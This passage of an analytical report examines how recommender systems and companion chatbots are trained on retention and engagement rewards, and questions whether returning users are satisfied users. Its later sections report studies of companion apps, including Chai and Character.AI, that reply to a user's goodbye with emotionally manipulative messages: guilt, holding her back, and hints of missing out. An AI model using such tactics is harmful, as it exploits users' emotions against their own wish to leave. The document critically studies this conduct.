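Some claims about scale are overstated. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a gain of 0.021% in weekly retention on Kuaishou's feed and equates a gain of 0.02% with "millions of additional active users". However, 0.02% of 400 million users is 80,000. The total reaches millions only by counting the same people again each day.

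### Does returning reflect satisfaction?

Cai and colleagues write that retention "reflects user satisfaction" and cite earlier papers in support. Their own live test can't confirm this, because its four measures all record whether, or how often, people open the app. They report no survey or measure of users' welfare, and even the immediate reward counts likes but not dislikes.

The claim has some force. Users can easily switch to another app, so a feed that disappoints them should eventually lose them. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) make a version of this argument in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*. They worry that a system trained on clicks will keep recommending "addictive content", which appeals at first but "quickly" loses the user's fondness. A reward for returning would correct this, because users would come back less once the appeal faded.

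This correction works only if the appeal fades. Content that builds a lasting habit would raise both clicks and returns, so a reward for short gaps between visits would favour it. The average Kuaishou user already spends more than two hours a day in the app, according to *SWIM*. Researchers can't tell from records of app use how many users would endorse spending that much time, so they also need experiments that ask users, or pay them to stay away.

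Cai and colleagues report neither the weights that the trained policy chose nor the kinds of video that users saw more often, so their results are equally consistent with RLUR serving users better and with it strengthening their habit. If the policy had learned to put more weight on follows and comments, that might suggest users were finding creators they cared about, whereas more weight on watch time would be less reassuring.

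Every level of the system is also built around getting users to return. Training penalises long gaps between visits, the live test compares policies by app openings and retention, and the company's goal is more daily users. Nothing in this process would identify a policy that brought people back against their better judgement.

### Later methods and the first survey

Most of the later work at Kuaishou improves the learning method but does not address this problem. Liu, Xue and colleagues describe retention as an overall estimate of a user's satisfaction at the end of a session, and use a generative flow network to assign credit for it to individual requests. The network learns to produce each possible session with a probability proportional to that session's reward. It assigns a "flow" to every state, and training makes the flow leaving one state match the flow entering the next. Because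 the flow at the end of the session must match the retention reward, credit for a quick return passes back through every earlier request.

Their combined reward for a session is

R × exp(α × total immediate reward)

where R is the retention reward and α sets the importance of immediate feedback. In their live test, R was 1 divided by the gap, and the immediate reward was watch time on a normalised scale. Halving the gap doubles the combined reward, but so does a large enough increase in viewing, which means a policy can make up for slower returns by getting people to watch more. In simulation, removing the immediate reward cut the click rate by 45% and lengthened the time until return by 4.7%, so engagement did help the policy learn to bring users back.

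The researchers ran the live test on two stages of the ranking process. At the first stage, next-day retention rose by 0.015% overall and by 0.069% among less active users, while watch time rose by 0.558%. At the second stage, retention rose by only 0.002% overall, which was not statistically significant. Watch time rose far more than retention at both stages. The researchers present both gains as successes, but a user who wanted to visit as often as before and watch less would not count the extra watch time as one.

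In *Sequential Recommendation for Optimizing Both Immediate Feedback and Long-term Retention*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) label each point in a user's past with the total reward that followed it. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns which recommendations went with which totals. To make a new recommendation, the system gives the transformer a target total and generates a list to match. This avoids estimating future rewards step by step. The two rewards are the click-through rate and how often the user returns. Another network uses each user's personal data to set the balance between them, which the user cannot adjust.

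Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) address changes in user behaviour in *AURO*. They found that on a popular short-video platform, users' average chance of returning the next day was about 70% in one week and 81% in another. A swing of 11 percentage points would hide any effect as small as RLUR's if the company only compared results before and after a launch. AURO adds a network that groups situations by the policy's expected performance in them, which helps it detect changes in behaviour. It also tries new actions more cautiously, by generating several and keeping the one with the best predicted result.

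In a two-week live test with about 25 million users a day, AURO raised the seven-day return rate by 0.0138% over RLUR, with a reported uncertainty of 0.0089%. ESCP, a rival method, gained 0.0123%, so the test doesn't clearly show that AURO retains users better than ESCP. AURO had clearer advantages in comments and time spent. Users also "unliked" videos at a lower rate, which suggests fewer bad recommendations.

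Another of Xue and colleagues' experiments shows how easily researchers in this field equate approval with return. They wanted to test AURO on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, but it doesn't contain the return signal they needed. They therefore assumed that people who rated a film more highly would come back sooner, and gave a one-star rating a retention reward of −1 and a five-star rating a reward of 3.

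The same assumption appears in a newer system for Kuaishou's search function. *SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a "satisfaction" score calculated entirely from behaviour. The score is zero if the user rewords her search after seeing the results. Otherwise, half the score depends on how soon she searches again, compared with her usual pattern, and half on whether she searches the next day. Rewording a search is reasonable evidence that the first results failed. But a user who finds a recipe and spends the afternoon cooking scores lower than one who finds it and searches for something else ten minutes later.

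In a two-month live test on 10% of search traffic, SaFRO reduced reworded searches by 0.319% and increased watch time by 0.611%, compared with a system trained for engagement. The drop in reworded searches suggests that search improved, but neither result shows that users were satisfied beyond the score's own definition of satisfaction.

Researchers elsewhere have looked for better signals of return. *Can psychological heuristics enable long term optimization*, a Stanford working paper, proposes training a retention model on the most memorable moments of a session, since a person's return can't be attributed to any single short video. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) mentions ranking models that use survey answers about whether people intend to return. A stated intention to return is closer to a considered choice than a log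 entry, but people can expect to return to something they wish they used less.

Kuaishou's clearest departure is a method that asks users for their opinion. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a question placed at the bottom of some videos: "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. It appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those lead to a click, so at most one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

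In ordinary training, clicks and watch time would outweigh such rare answers. The researchers so use the answers to train a small, separate part of the ranking model, and push the main ranking towards the videos that this part scores highly. The method doesn't use reinforcement learning on return times, and the main ranking still learns from behaviour.

In a week-long test in two areas of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.929% in one and 0.531% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.652% and 1.129%. A seven-day retention measure rose by 0.042% and 0.043%. These retention gains are similar in size to those from methods aimed directly at retention, which is some evidence that satisfaction with individual videos and returning to the app go together. But time spent in the app also rose, by 0.401% and 0.344%, so we can't tell from this test whether satisfaction brought people back.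 The same question supplied both the training signal and the measure of satisfaction, so part of the rise in satisfied answers may reflect the policy getting better at producing that answer.

None of this measures whether users approve of their viewing on reflection. Li, He and colleagues chose the question to capture the immediate experience of a single video, and they distinguish it from questionnaires about users' values. A user could truthfully answer "satisfied" after every video in an evening and still wish she had gone to bed two hours earlier.

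## Pinterest, Spotify, Netflix and Google: early signals as stand-ins for lasting satisfaction

Kuaishou could reward return visits directly because many of its users come back within hours. Other services have to wait longer. A podcast recommendation may lead to two months of listening, and by then the listener has received many other recommendations, so it is even harder than at Kuaishou to credit a return to any one of them. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare the task to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. Returns are also rare events, as Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) note in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*.

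Many firms therefore reward a surrogate, an early signal that predicts the later outcome. This also makes learning easier, because a system that plans no further than the next click can still favour lasting outcomes if the reward for that click is a forecast of what will follow. How well this works depends on how accurate the forecast is, and on whether it stays accurate once a policy is trained to raise it.

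### When a signal can replace the outcome

Medicine has the same difficulty. As Maystre and colleagues explain, a clinical trial may judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure when waiting for heart attacks would take too long. In 2019 Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the surrogate index, which combines several early signals into one forecast. An analyst first uses records of past customers to work out what usually followed each pattern of signals:

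index(s) = average retention of past customers whose early signals were s

She then runs a short experiment, looks up the index for each customer in it, and compares the two groups:

estimated effect = average index under the new version − average index under the old version

Even with random assignment, this estimate is correct only if two conditions hold. The signals must predict retention in the experiment the same way they did in the records. The new version must also affect retention only through the signals, so customers with the same signals should be equally likely to stay whichever version they had.

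Signals that predict retention well but fail this condition are easy to find. The audiobook service might have 1,000 new subscribers: 400 enthusiasts, who renew 90% of the time, and 600 casual listeners, who renew 40% of the time. In the first week, 300 of the enthusiasts and 100 of the casual listeners save a book for later. Saving a book doesn't affect anyone's decision to renew, but savers renew much more often than non-savers because most savers are enthusiasts.

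The service now adds a prompt that gets another 300 casual listeners to save a book. The table shows what happens if the prompt is harmless, and what happens if it irritates the casual listeners enough to lower their renewal rate from 40% to 35%.

| | Savers | Renewal among savers | Renewal among non-savers | Overall renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 400 | 77.5% | 48.3% | 60% |
| Harmless prompt | 700 | 61.4% | 56.7% | 60% |
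| Irritating prompt | 700 | 58.6% | 53.3% | 57% |

Overall renewal stays at 60% or falls to 57%, although an index built from the first row predicts that 700 savers will raise it to 68.8%. A policy rewarded for saves would learn to show the prompt in either case.

If saving were a valid surrogate, savers would renew at the same rate with and without the prompt, but in the table their rate drops from 77.5% without it to 61.4% with it. To detect such an error, the service has to run at least some experiments until the renewals come in, and compare the predicted effect with the real one. Those experiments should test the kinds of change that the policy will be able to make. A strong correlation between the signal and renewal when the service changes nothing is much weaker evidence, because a policy will raise the signal in whatever way is easiest.

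### Pinterest: saved images and deeper sessions

Pinterest users browse images called Pins and save the ones they like to their profile. When somebody taps a Pin, a feed called Related Pins appears beneath it, and this feed carries about half of Pinterest's traffic. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, trained this feed to favour Pins that people would save and then look at again.

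The ranking model already predicted how likely a user was to tap, save or click through each Pin, and added up the predictions using weights. The researchers added one more prediction:

score = existing score + u × P(user saves the Pin and revisits it)

They set u, the weight on a save and revisit, at 1.27 times the weight on saving. If saves have a weight of 1 and we ignore the other predictions, a Pin with a 10% chance of a save and a 1% chance of a save and revisit scores 0.113. A Pin with chances of 9% and 3% scores 0.128, so it ranks higher even though fewer people would save it.

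A revisit meant the user saw the Pin again on her profile on the day she saved it, or tapped it there within the week. Same-day sightings occurred for 25.8% of saves, and taps within the week occurred for 9%. Most of the positive examples were therefore probably sightings, which the researchers say include accidental scrolling.

The case for this surrogate began with the finding that users who revisited a saved Pin sooner were active on more days in the following month. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that active users may come back sooner anyway, which is the audiobook problem again, yet they claim in their conclusion to establish "causal links" between saved Pins and retention. Their live test, which ran for two months in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group, is better evidence. Taps on saved Pins within a week rose by 1.18%, total time on Pinterest by 0.39% and active users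 by 0.10%. Since the company assigned users at random, the new ranking very likely brought more people back. The test can't show that revisits were the reason, because people also saved more Pins and spent longer browsing.

Under the new reward, saves increased most in topics such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and fell in finance, health and quotations. People save many Pins about health, parenting and crafts but revisit them less often. The reward favours pictures of kitchens that someone keeps returning to over a stretching routine that someone saves, learns and never needs to look at again, although the second person has arguably got more from Pinterest. Health Pins also get an unusually large share of their revisits three to six days after the save, which suggests that some of their value comes after the seven-day window closes.

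A second Pinterest team, with some of the same members, searched more systematically for signals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, from July 2026, starts with people who were active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict this change from a single day's behaviour. Given one user who made the change and one who didn't, the model ranked the first as more likely to change 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

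Their most useful finding is that some signals changed direction when measured differently. Clicks and light browsing across many categories appeared to predict higher activity later, but they predicted lower activity once the researchers divided actions by the number of Pins a user had seen and compared the result with her own recent habits. Suppose a user normally clicks on 10 of the 50 Pins she sees, and today clicks on 20 out of 200. Her clicks have doubled, but her rate of clicking has halved, which may mean she can't find what she wants. Saves and long chains of related Pins predicted higher activity under both methods.

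From this the researchers built a reward for what happens after a recommendation:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r is the value of each later action in the session, such as a save, download or screenshot, and γ is again the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, a save worth 1 at the next step and a download worth 2 at the third step add up to 1 + 0.81 × 2, or 2.62. The ranking model learns to predict these rewards by ordinary supervised learning. The team then weights the predictions to improve retention while keeping immediate engagement steady, so retention is a selection metric here too.

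In live tests of this reward, the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.36%, and weekly active users rose by about 0.1%. The researchers explain such gains by arguing that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead users to return sooner. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is observational, so something else could explain the pattern. For example, someone planning a wedding will browse for longer and return sooner whatever the feed shows her.

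The team also tried a penalty for Pins that people open and abandon within a second without further action. In the first launch, the home feed's averages improved, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement trending downwards among less active users. For these users, a look of half a second or more was a reasonable sign of interest, so the one-second threshold penalised Pins they might have wanted. The team lowered the threshold for less active users to half a second and adjusted the penalty's weight. In a month-long test, the trends were then positive for both less active and more active users. The first version would have passed a short test judged on averages, even though it was apparently driving away less active users, the group Pinterest most needed to keep.

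### Spotify: will the listener come back to this show?

Maystre and colleagues noticed that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. Spotify's existing system recommended the show with the highest predicted chance of a first listen. They multiplied this chance by a forecast of what would follow:

score = P(listen) × (1 + expected later days with the show)

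The forecast covers about 60 days. A celebrity interview with a 10% chance of a listen and two expected later days of listening scores 0.3. A history series with a 6% chance and nine expected later days scores 0.6, so the system recommends the series. The researchers trained the forecast on people who had discovered each show, anywhere in the app, more than 60 days earlier.

This is a simplified version of a more careful formula, which gives a recommendation credit only for what it changes:

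value = [P(listen if recommended) − P(listen otherwise)] × [later days after a listen − later days without one]

The first "later days" term includes the day of the listen itself. For shows that a user has never tried, the subtracted terms are close to zero, because she is unlikely to find a particular show on her own. For familiar shows, they matter a great deal. If a user has a 90% chance of playing her usual news podcast when the app recommends it and an 88% chance when it doesn't, the recommendation adds only 2 percentage points. If she has drifted away from a show, and a recommendation raises her chance of playing it from 3% to 15%, it adds 12 points, six times as much. Spotify tested this full version only on historical data.

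The researchers first tested the simplified score with a home-screen banner in twelve markets. The banner promoted shows that editors had picked from Spotify's exclusive titles, so the choice of shows already reflected a commercial goal. The researchers gave each user one personalised recommendation and followed them for 60 days. Among the 63% of users for whom the choice of method could make a difference, fewer tried the recommended show than under the old system, but average listening to that show rose by 81% and days spent with it by 32%.

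In a nine-week test on a row of recommended podcasts, the new ranking had a smaller but broader effect. By the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher than under the old ranking. The number of people who found at least one show they kept listening to rose by 5.4%. The benefit took many weeks to build, so a two-week test would have underestimated it.

Of the designs here, Spotify's has the most direct check on its surrogate. The forecast treats all first listens alike, however the person found the show. That could easily be wrong, since a person who searches for a podcast may be keener than one who taps a banner. But the forecasts almost perfectly matched what banner listeners did over the next 60 days. This supports using a first listen to predict a listening habit, though it doesn't test whether listening habits predict keeping a subscription.

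The researchers' model leaves out that second step. It assumes that each user has a fixed chance of leaving, whatever the app recommends, so the policy gets no credit for preventing a cancellation. The researchers narrowed the problem on purpose. In their illustrative offline experiments, a general method that tried to learn the effect on all later listening needed up to 120,000 times as much data. The reward counts days of listening rather than hours, so a ten-minute episode counts as much as a whole afternoon. This removes one reason to encourage bingeing, but it makes a daily habit the explicit target.

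A 60-day forecast is harder to make for a new show, which has no 60-day record. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) addresses this by updating a belief about a show's long-term value as partial evidence arrives, such as ten days of listening. In an A/B test on a system with hundreds of millions of users, this worked better than either relying on short-term signals or waiting for the full outcome.

### Netflix: some plays count for more

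Netflix describes a similar aim. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue that clicks and other short-term measures may not fully capture lasting satisfaction. A year earlier, the same team set out a framework for designing better rewards for contextual bandits in *Reward innovation for long-term member satisfaction*.

Netflix has since used the framework in a much larger model. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, describe a language model that reads a text summary of a member's viewing history and scores every title in the catalogue. Training teaches it to predict what members watched or otherwise valued, but some examples count for more than others:

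loss = − Σ w × log P(title the member chose)

Separate reward models set the weight w, giving more weight to viewing that, in past data, was associated with members returning to the service, exploring more of the catalogue or staying engaged over time. If one play has a weight of 2 and another a weight of 0.5, the same prediction error adds four times as much to the training loss for the first. The model therefore learns to favour the kinds of viewing associated with these outcomes, but it does not estimate the effect of any recommendation.

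Netflix also uses the weights to balance films against games, live events and podcasts, and new titles against old ones. Li and colleagues list this balance as a business requirement, though members might find the variety useful. When one number combines the company's promotional needs with a forecast of the member's satisfaction, a rise in it could come from either.

The researchers tested GenRec on about 10% of Netflix's traffic for four weeks. It raised the company's core online metric, which they don't define, by 0.006%. They call this statistically significant, which it may well be at Netflix's size. But the test compared a new language model with an older system of a different kind, so it can't show how much the reward weights contributed. The researchers also publish no check that the weights predict what happens when a policy optimises for them. Reinforcement learning gave further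 gains in early trials, but they judged the training too expensive for now.

### Google: a reward that needs a satisfied user

The three companies above infer satisfaction from behaviour. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead puts users' own answers into the reward. An earlier version of the work, *Driving User Satisfaction via Reward Shaping in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2022), warned of a gap between the behaviour a system observes and what users want.

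The Google team examined more than two million survey answers from a large commercial platform. On average, people who finished more of an item rated it higher. But people who finished the same proportion often gave very different ratings, so completion was a poor guide to any one person's opinion.

Answers are too rare to use directly. The platform asks users to rate an item from their recent history on a scale of one to five, and only about 2% respond. Thousands of interactions go by for each answer. The researchers therefore trained a second network to estimate p, the probability that a user would have given an item four or five stars if she had answered. The reward combines this estimate with engagement:

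reward = engagement × p if p is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise

Ten minutes with an item at p = 0.9 earns 9 points, while twenty minutes at p = 0.7 earns nothing because 0.7 doesn't meet the threshold. The threshold was important. When the researchers multiplied engagement by p without it, unsatisfying engagement fell, but satisfying engagement didn't rise by a statistically significant amount.

They trained the policy with REINFORCE, a method that makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the total reward that followed it. The policy proposes candidates, and a separate system decides which of them users see. A live test lasting over a month compared this policy with one that learned from engagement alone. The new reward increased five-star answers by 0.48% and reduced one- and two-star answers by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11%, and users dismissed 3.03% fewer recommendations.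 The results for likes and dismissals are more convincing because the satisfaction network had not trained on them.

Christakopoulou and colleagues also report a 0.23% rise in "satisfied engagement" and a 0.93% fall in unsatisfied engagement. Both figures rely on a model that predicts survey answers, which is separate from the one used in training but would share any bias in who answers the surveys. The researchers don't report whether people returned more or less often, so the test doesn't show whether this reward helps or hurts retention.

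### People who don't answer

A satisfaction model relies on the assumption that people who ignored the survey would have answered like similar people who responded. But users may be more inclined to answer about things they loved, as the Google researchers point out. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video, and 600 of them are satisfied. If 3% of the satisfied viewers answer and 1% of the others do, the platform gets 18 good ratings and 4 bad ones. The video appears to satisfy 82% of its viewers when the true figure is 60%. It therefore clears the 0.75 threshold and earns a reward, although the true figure would have earned it nothing.

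The researchers gave bad ratings three to five times as much weight in training, which helped the network tell good items from bad. They then adjusted its predictions to match the proportions in the real answers, which brings the estimate in the example back to 82%. Correcting that estimate would require knowing how the viewers who didn't answer felt, perhaps by paying a random sample of them to respond.

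The network may also learn as much about the people rating as about the items. It predicted ratings as well from a user's history and circumstances alone as from the item's features alone. If it gives generous raters high values of p for almost everything, their viewing will usually earn a reward, while viewing by harder-to-please users will often earn zero. The policy would then learn mostly from people who are easy to satisfy.

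Behavioural signals can also be unrepresentative. At Pinterest, the most active users save far more Pins than others, so Jiang and colleagues had few examples of revisits from occasional users, who may be the most important group for a retention policy to reach. Likes are no more representative, because most people never press the button. This is partly why the Google team preferred surveys, which the platform shows uniformly to all users, even if few respond.

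Spotify's forecast covers the next two months but counts only listening. Google's survey collects opinions, but about one recent item, so like Kuaishou's questionnaire it can miss regret about a whole evening. Google's reward also still grows with engagement, so helping a user who wants to be just as satisfied in less time would lower it. An hour at p = 0.8 earns 48 points, while twenty minutes at p = 1 earns 20.

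None of these rewards measures endorsement. The ones at Pinterest, Spotify and Netflix only predict continued use. Google's comes closer because it depends on what people say about individual items.

The later outcome in the surrogate index doesn't have to be retention. After three months, a company could ask a random sample of customers whether they were glad of the time they had spent, then look for early signals that predict their answers. Those signals would need the same experimental checks as any others, and preference shift could still affect the answers. But ranking by those signals might put the stretching routine above the kitchens.

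## Companion chatbots: Chai's reward model and messages that discourage leaving

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and people open the app mainly for the conversation. The policy's action is a written reply, which can vary far more than a choice between videos or discounts. For example, a reply can be funny or dull, or it can ask the user not to leave.

Most companies that make companion chatbots publish little about how they train them. Chai, which started in Cambridge, England, in 2020 and later moved to California, is an exception. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used data on its customers' behaviour to get them to return more often.

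### Labels taken from behaviour

Irvine and colleagues started with GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. To tell engaging replies from dull ones, they labelled each reply by what the customer did next, because paying people to rank replies is slow and expensive.

The first label is 1 if the user sends at least K more messages after a reply, and 0 otherwise. With K set at 2, the last two replies in a conversation of ten get a 0 and the other eight get a 1. The second label is 1 unless the user presses a button to replace the reply with a new one. Chai says on its blog that users do this for about 20% of replies. A third label uses star ratings, which the app requests for 5% of replies.

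Whether a user continues a conversation is an ambiguous sign of its quality. Users may leave a good conversation because their train has arrived, or keep replying because they are arguing with the chatbot. Regenerating a reply shows the user's opinion more directly, because the user has read the reply and rejected it.

The researchers trained a smaller language model, the reward model, to predict these labels. It reads the recent conversation and a possible reply, and calculates

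R(reply) = P(label = 1, given the reply and the conversation so far)

The training data came from 50 million partial conversations. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

### Choosing one reply in four

When a user sends a message, the chatbot generates N possible replies, normally four. The reward model scores each one, and the app shows the user only the reply with the highest score.

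This procedure selects outputs but does not update the chatbot's weights by reinforcement learning. If Chai switched off the reward model, the chatbot would write exactly as it did before. Irvine and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a later step.

Selection can only show users replies the chatbot would sometimes have written anyway, but it can noticeably change how often they see each kind. If the chatbot writes a certain kind of reply 5% of the time, at least one of four drafts will be of that kind 19% of the time. If the reward model always scores that kind highest, users will see it almost four times as often as they would without selection.

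Using eight drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, and using sixteen lengthened them by 13.6%. But doubling the number of drafts doubles the computation needed, and an extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai calls retention its "north star" metric and defines it as the share of new users who send at least one message on day 30. Because this takes a month to measure, the team used average conversation length as a surrogate. They normally compared a new reward model with no reward model for about twelve hours, and tested it for retention only if it lengthened conversations more than the previous best had. The team therefore used conversation length and retention to choose between reward models, which were trained on the behavioural labels.

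One experiment shows the risk of selecting in this order. Irvine and colleagues followed four groups of new users for thirty days. One group had no reward model, and the other three each had one trained on a different label. The table shows the changes relative to the group without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Rate of regenerated replies | Retention at day 30 |
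|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Rewarding replies that users didn't regenerate barely lengthened conversations but improved retention twice as much. Under the team's usual procedure, the second reward model would probably have looked like a failure after twelve hours and never reached a retention test.

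The reported uncertainty for each retention figure is about 4.5 percentage points. The gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is about twice the combined uncertainty, so it is probably real. The gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could easily be due to chance. The researchers don't say what share of users stayed without a reward model. If it was 5%, a 30.3% gain would raise it to about 6.5%.

Irvine and colleagues don't explain why conversation length and retention diverged. Regeneration doesn't account for it, since users regenerated about 8% fewer replies in all three groups. One possible reason is that some replies prolong a conversation without making the user want another one the next day. For example, a chatbot that ends every message with a question will get more answers, but users may tire of the habit. According to VoiceRank's summary of a sponsored podcast, Chai's founder and engineers discussed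 this habit in chatbots trained for engagement, though that is weak evidence about Chai's own chatbot.

The paper's abstract combines figures from different experiments when it says that the method lengthens conversations by up to 70%, which "translates to" a retention gain of more than 30%. In the thirty-day test, the reward model that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. The paper also has unfinished passages, including a result given as "X%", which is a reason not to rely heavily on its exact numbers.

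Irvine and colleagues report no measure of wellbeing, such as whether users felt less lonely after a month, slept worse or were glad of the time they had spent. The star ratings are opinions, but each covers only one reply, just as Kuaishou's questionnaire covers single videos. 84% of the ratings are the maximum of four stars.

### Chai's later training and safety measures

Chai soon began training the chatbot itself by reinforcement learning. According to a timeline on its website, in May 2023 it used proximal policy optimisation, which makes high-scoring replies more likely while limiting how much each update changes the model. The stated aim was to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". The reward now changed the chatbot's weights, so the chatbot could learn to write replies it would rarely have produced before. This aim matches the label that had done least for retention in Chai's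 own test, although a larger reward model deployed the next month also covered regenerated replies.

According to the timeline, two later methods raised engagement further. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, raised it by 20% in March 2024. Group relative policy optimisation, which favours replies that score above the average of several drafts, raised it by 15% a year later. The timeline doesn't define engagement or describe the tests. By November 2025, Chai's stated goal for its newest models was "increasing user revenue and screentime". Chai's *Applied Research* similarly presents "monetization and engagement" as the metrics that rise when its AI improves. Chai's *AI Post Training* says that using ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning continues to bring improvement, but doesn't name the reward.

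Chai published its safety measures separately in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), which lists three pillars: safeguarding content, keeping the system stable and robust, and making its operation transparent and traceable. In a press release, Chai (2026) announced a minimum age of 18, a safety centre in the app, and software that detects signs of suicide or self-harm and directs users to human help. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, had questioned four companion companies, including Chai, and found that none had robust age checks. It reports that Chai has since restricted free access to its companions and now requires a subscription.

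In July 2026, while Apple was reviewing the app, Chai's founder William Beauchamp said the company wanted to delight customers and "protect the long-term wellbeing" of customers and the community. *Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire, 2026), which quotes him, describes a new system of safeguards and human oversight. Staff test the system by trying to get around it. The release reports no measurements of wellbeing and describes Chai as "designed to be the most engaging social AI".

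These measures mainly address harmful content, users in crisis and children. They don't limit how strongly training may encourage an adult to keep talking. China has gone further. Cuthbertson's *Apple removes AI chatbot after inappropriate messages to children* reports that in July Chinese authorities told domestic companion platforms to adopt strict safeguards against psychological dependence.

### When a user says goodbye

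*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the chatbot, and in more than half of the longest ones. A farewell is a clear signal that the user wants to stop, and it gives the app one last chance to reply.

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. In each conversation, the language model GPT-4o played the user for four pairs of messages, and then the researchers sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although no real users were saying goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two of them judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

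They classified 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average for these five apps is 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. None of its replies were manipulative, and including it lowers the average to 31.2%. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary for an August 2026 talk, gives the share in leading apps as "over one-third".

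The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, and some replies used more than one. They then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for fifteen minutes, sent a goodbye message and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 adults read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would intend to stop using it.

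| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Says the user may not go, or holds her back | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Presses her to answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Says she is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
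| Says her absence will hurt the chatbot | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, appeared in 3.2% of the manipulative replies. The other five all kept people talking longer than a neutral reply did. The most effective was the hint "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People who saw it stayed an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 after a neutral reply.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity but not enjoyment, so enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the user answered politely, as though worried about being rude. Anger also led people to write more, usually to object. A reward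 based on the number of messages would increase in all of these cases.

An important limitation of the experiment is that the researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so it didn't test the messages on people who really wanted to sleep or get back to work. Such people might have left sooner. On the other hand, someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it much harder to leave than a paid participant who was new to it.

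In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) interviewed De Freitas about the findings. De Freitas's team had earlier found that companions can make people feel less lonely, and he said that developers could in theory provide such benefits without the harms. He compared the difference to that between a good friend, whom people also talk to repeatedly, and a needy person who demands constant attention.

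### Deleting the account

Character.AI also appeals to emotion when someone tries to leave for good. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that a pop-up on Character.AI's account deletion page reads, "You'll lose everything…the love we shared…and the memories we have together." Like Amazon's cancellation pages, the pop-up appears after the customer has decided to leave. The article includes no reply from Character.AI, and De Freitas and colleagues' paper includes none from the companies they tested.

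A team led by Karen Shen at the University of British Columbia found the message while studying 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they might be. The team compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, such as conflict and relapse. They found three patterns: role play in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment to the chatbot, and endless questions and answers. Some people felt anxious when they tried to stop, or said their use was damaging their work, studies or relationships.

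Chatbot addiction is not a clinical diagnosis, and people who post about it online aren't typical users, so the study can't show how common the problem is. It does show that some people return against their own wishes. One wrote, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it." Chai's retention metric would count such a person as a success if they sent a message on day 30. Shen and her colleagues blame loneliness, the agreeableness of chatbots and the design of the apps. Some users had cut down by taking up other hobbies, and building relationships with people helped most for those who were emotionally attached to a chatbot.

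### Would a retention reward produce these messages?

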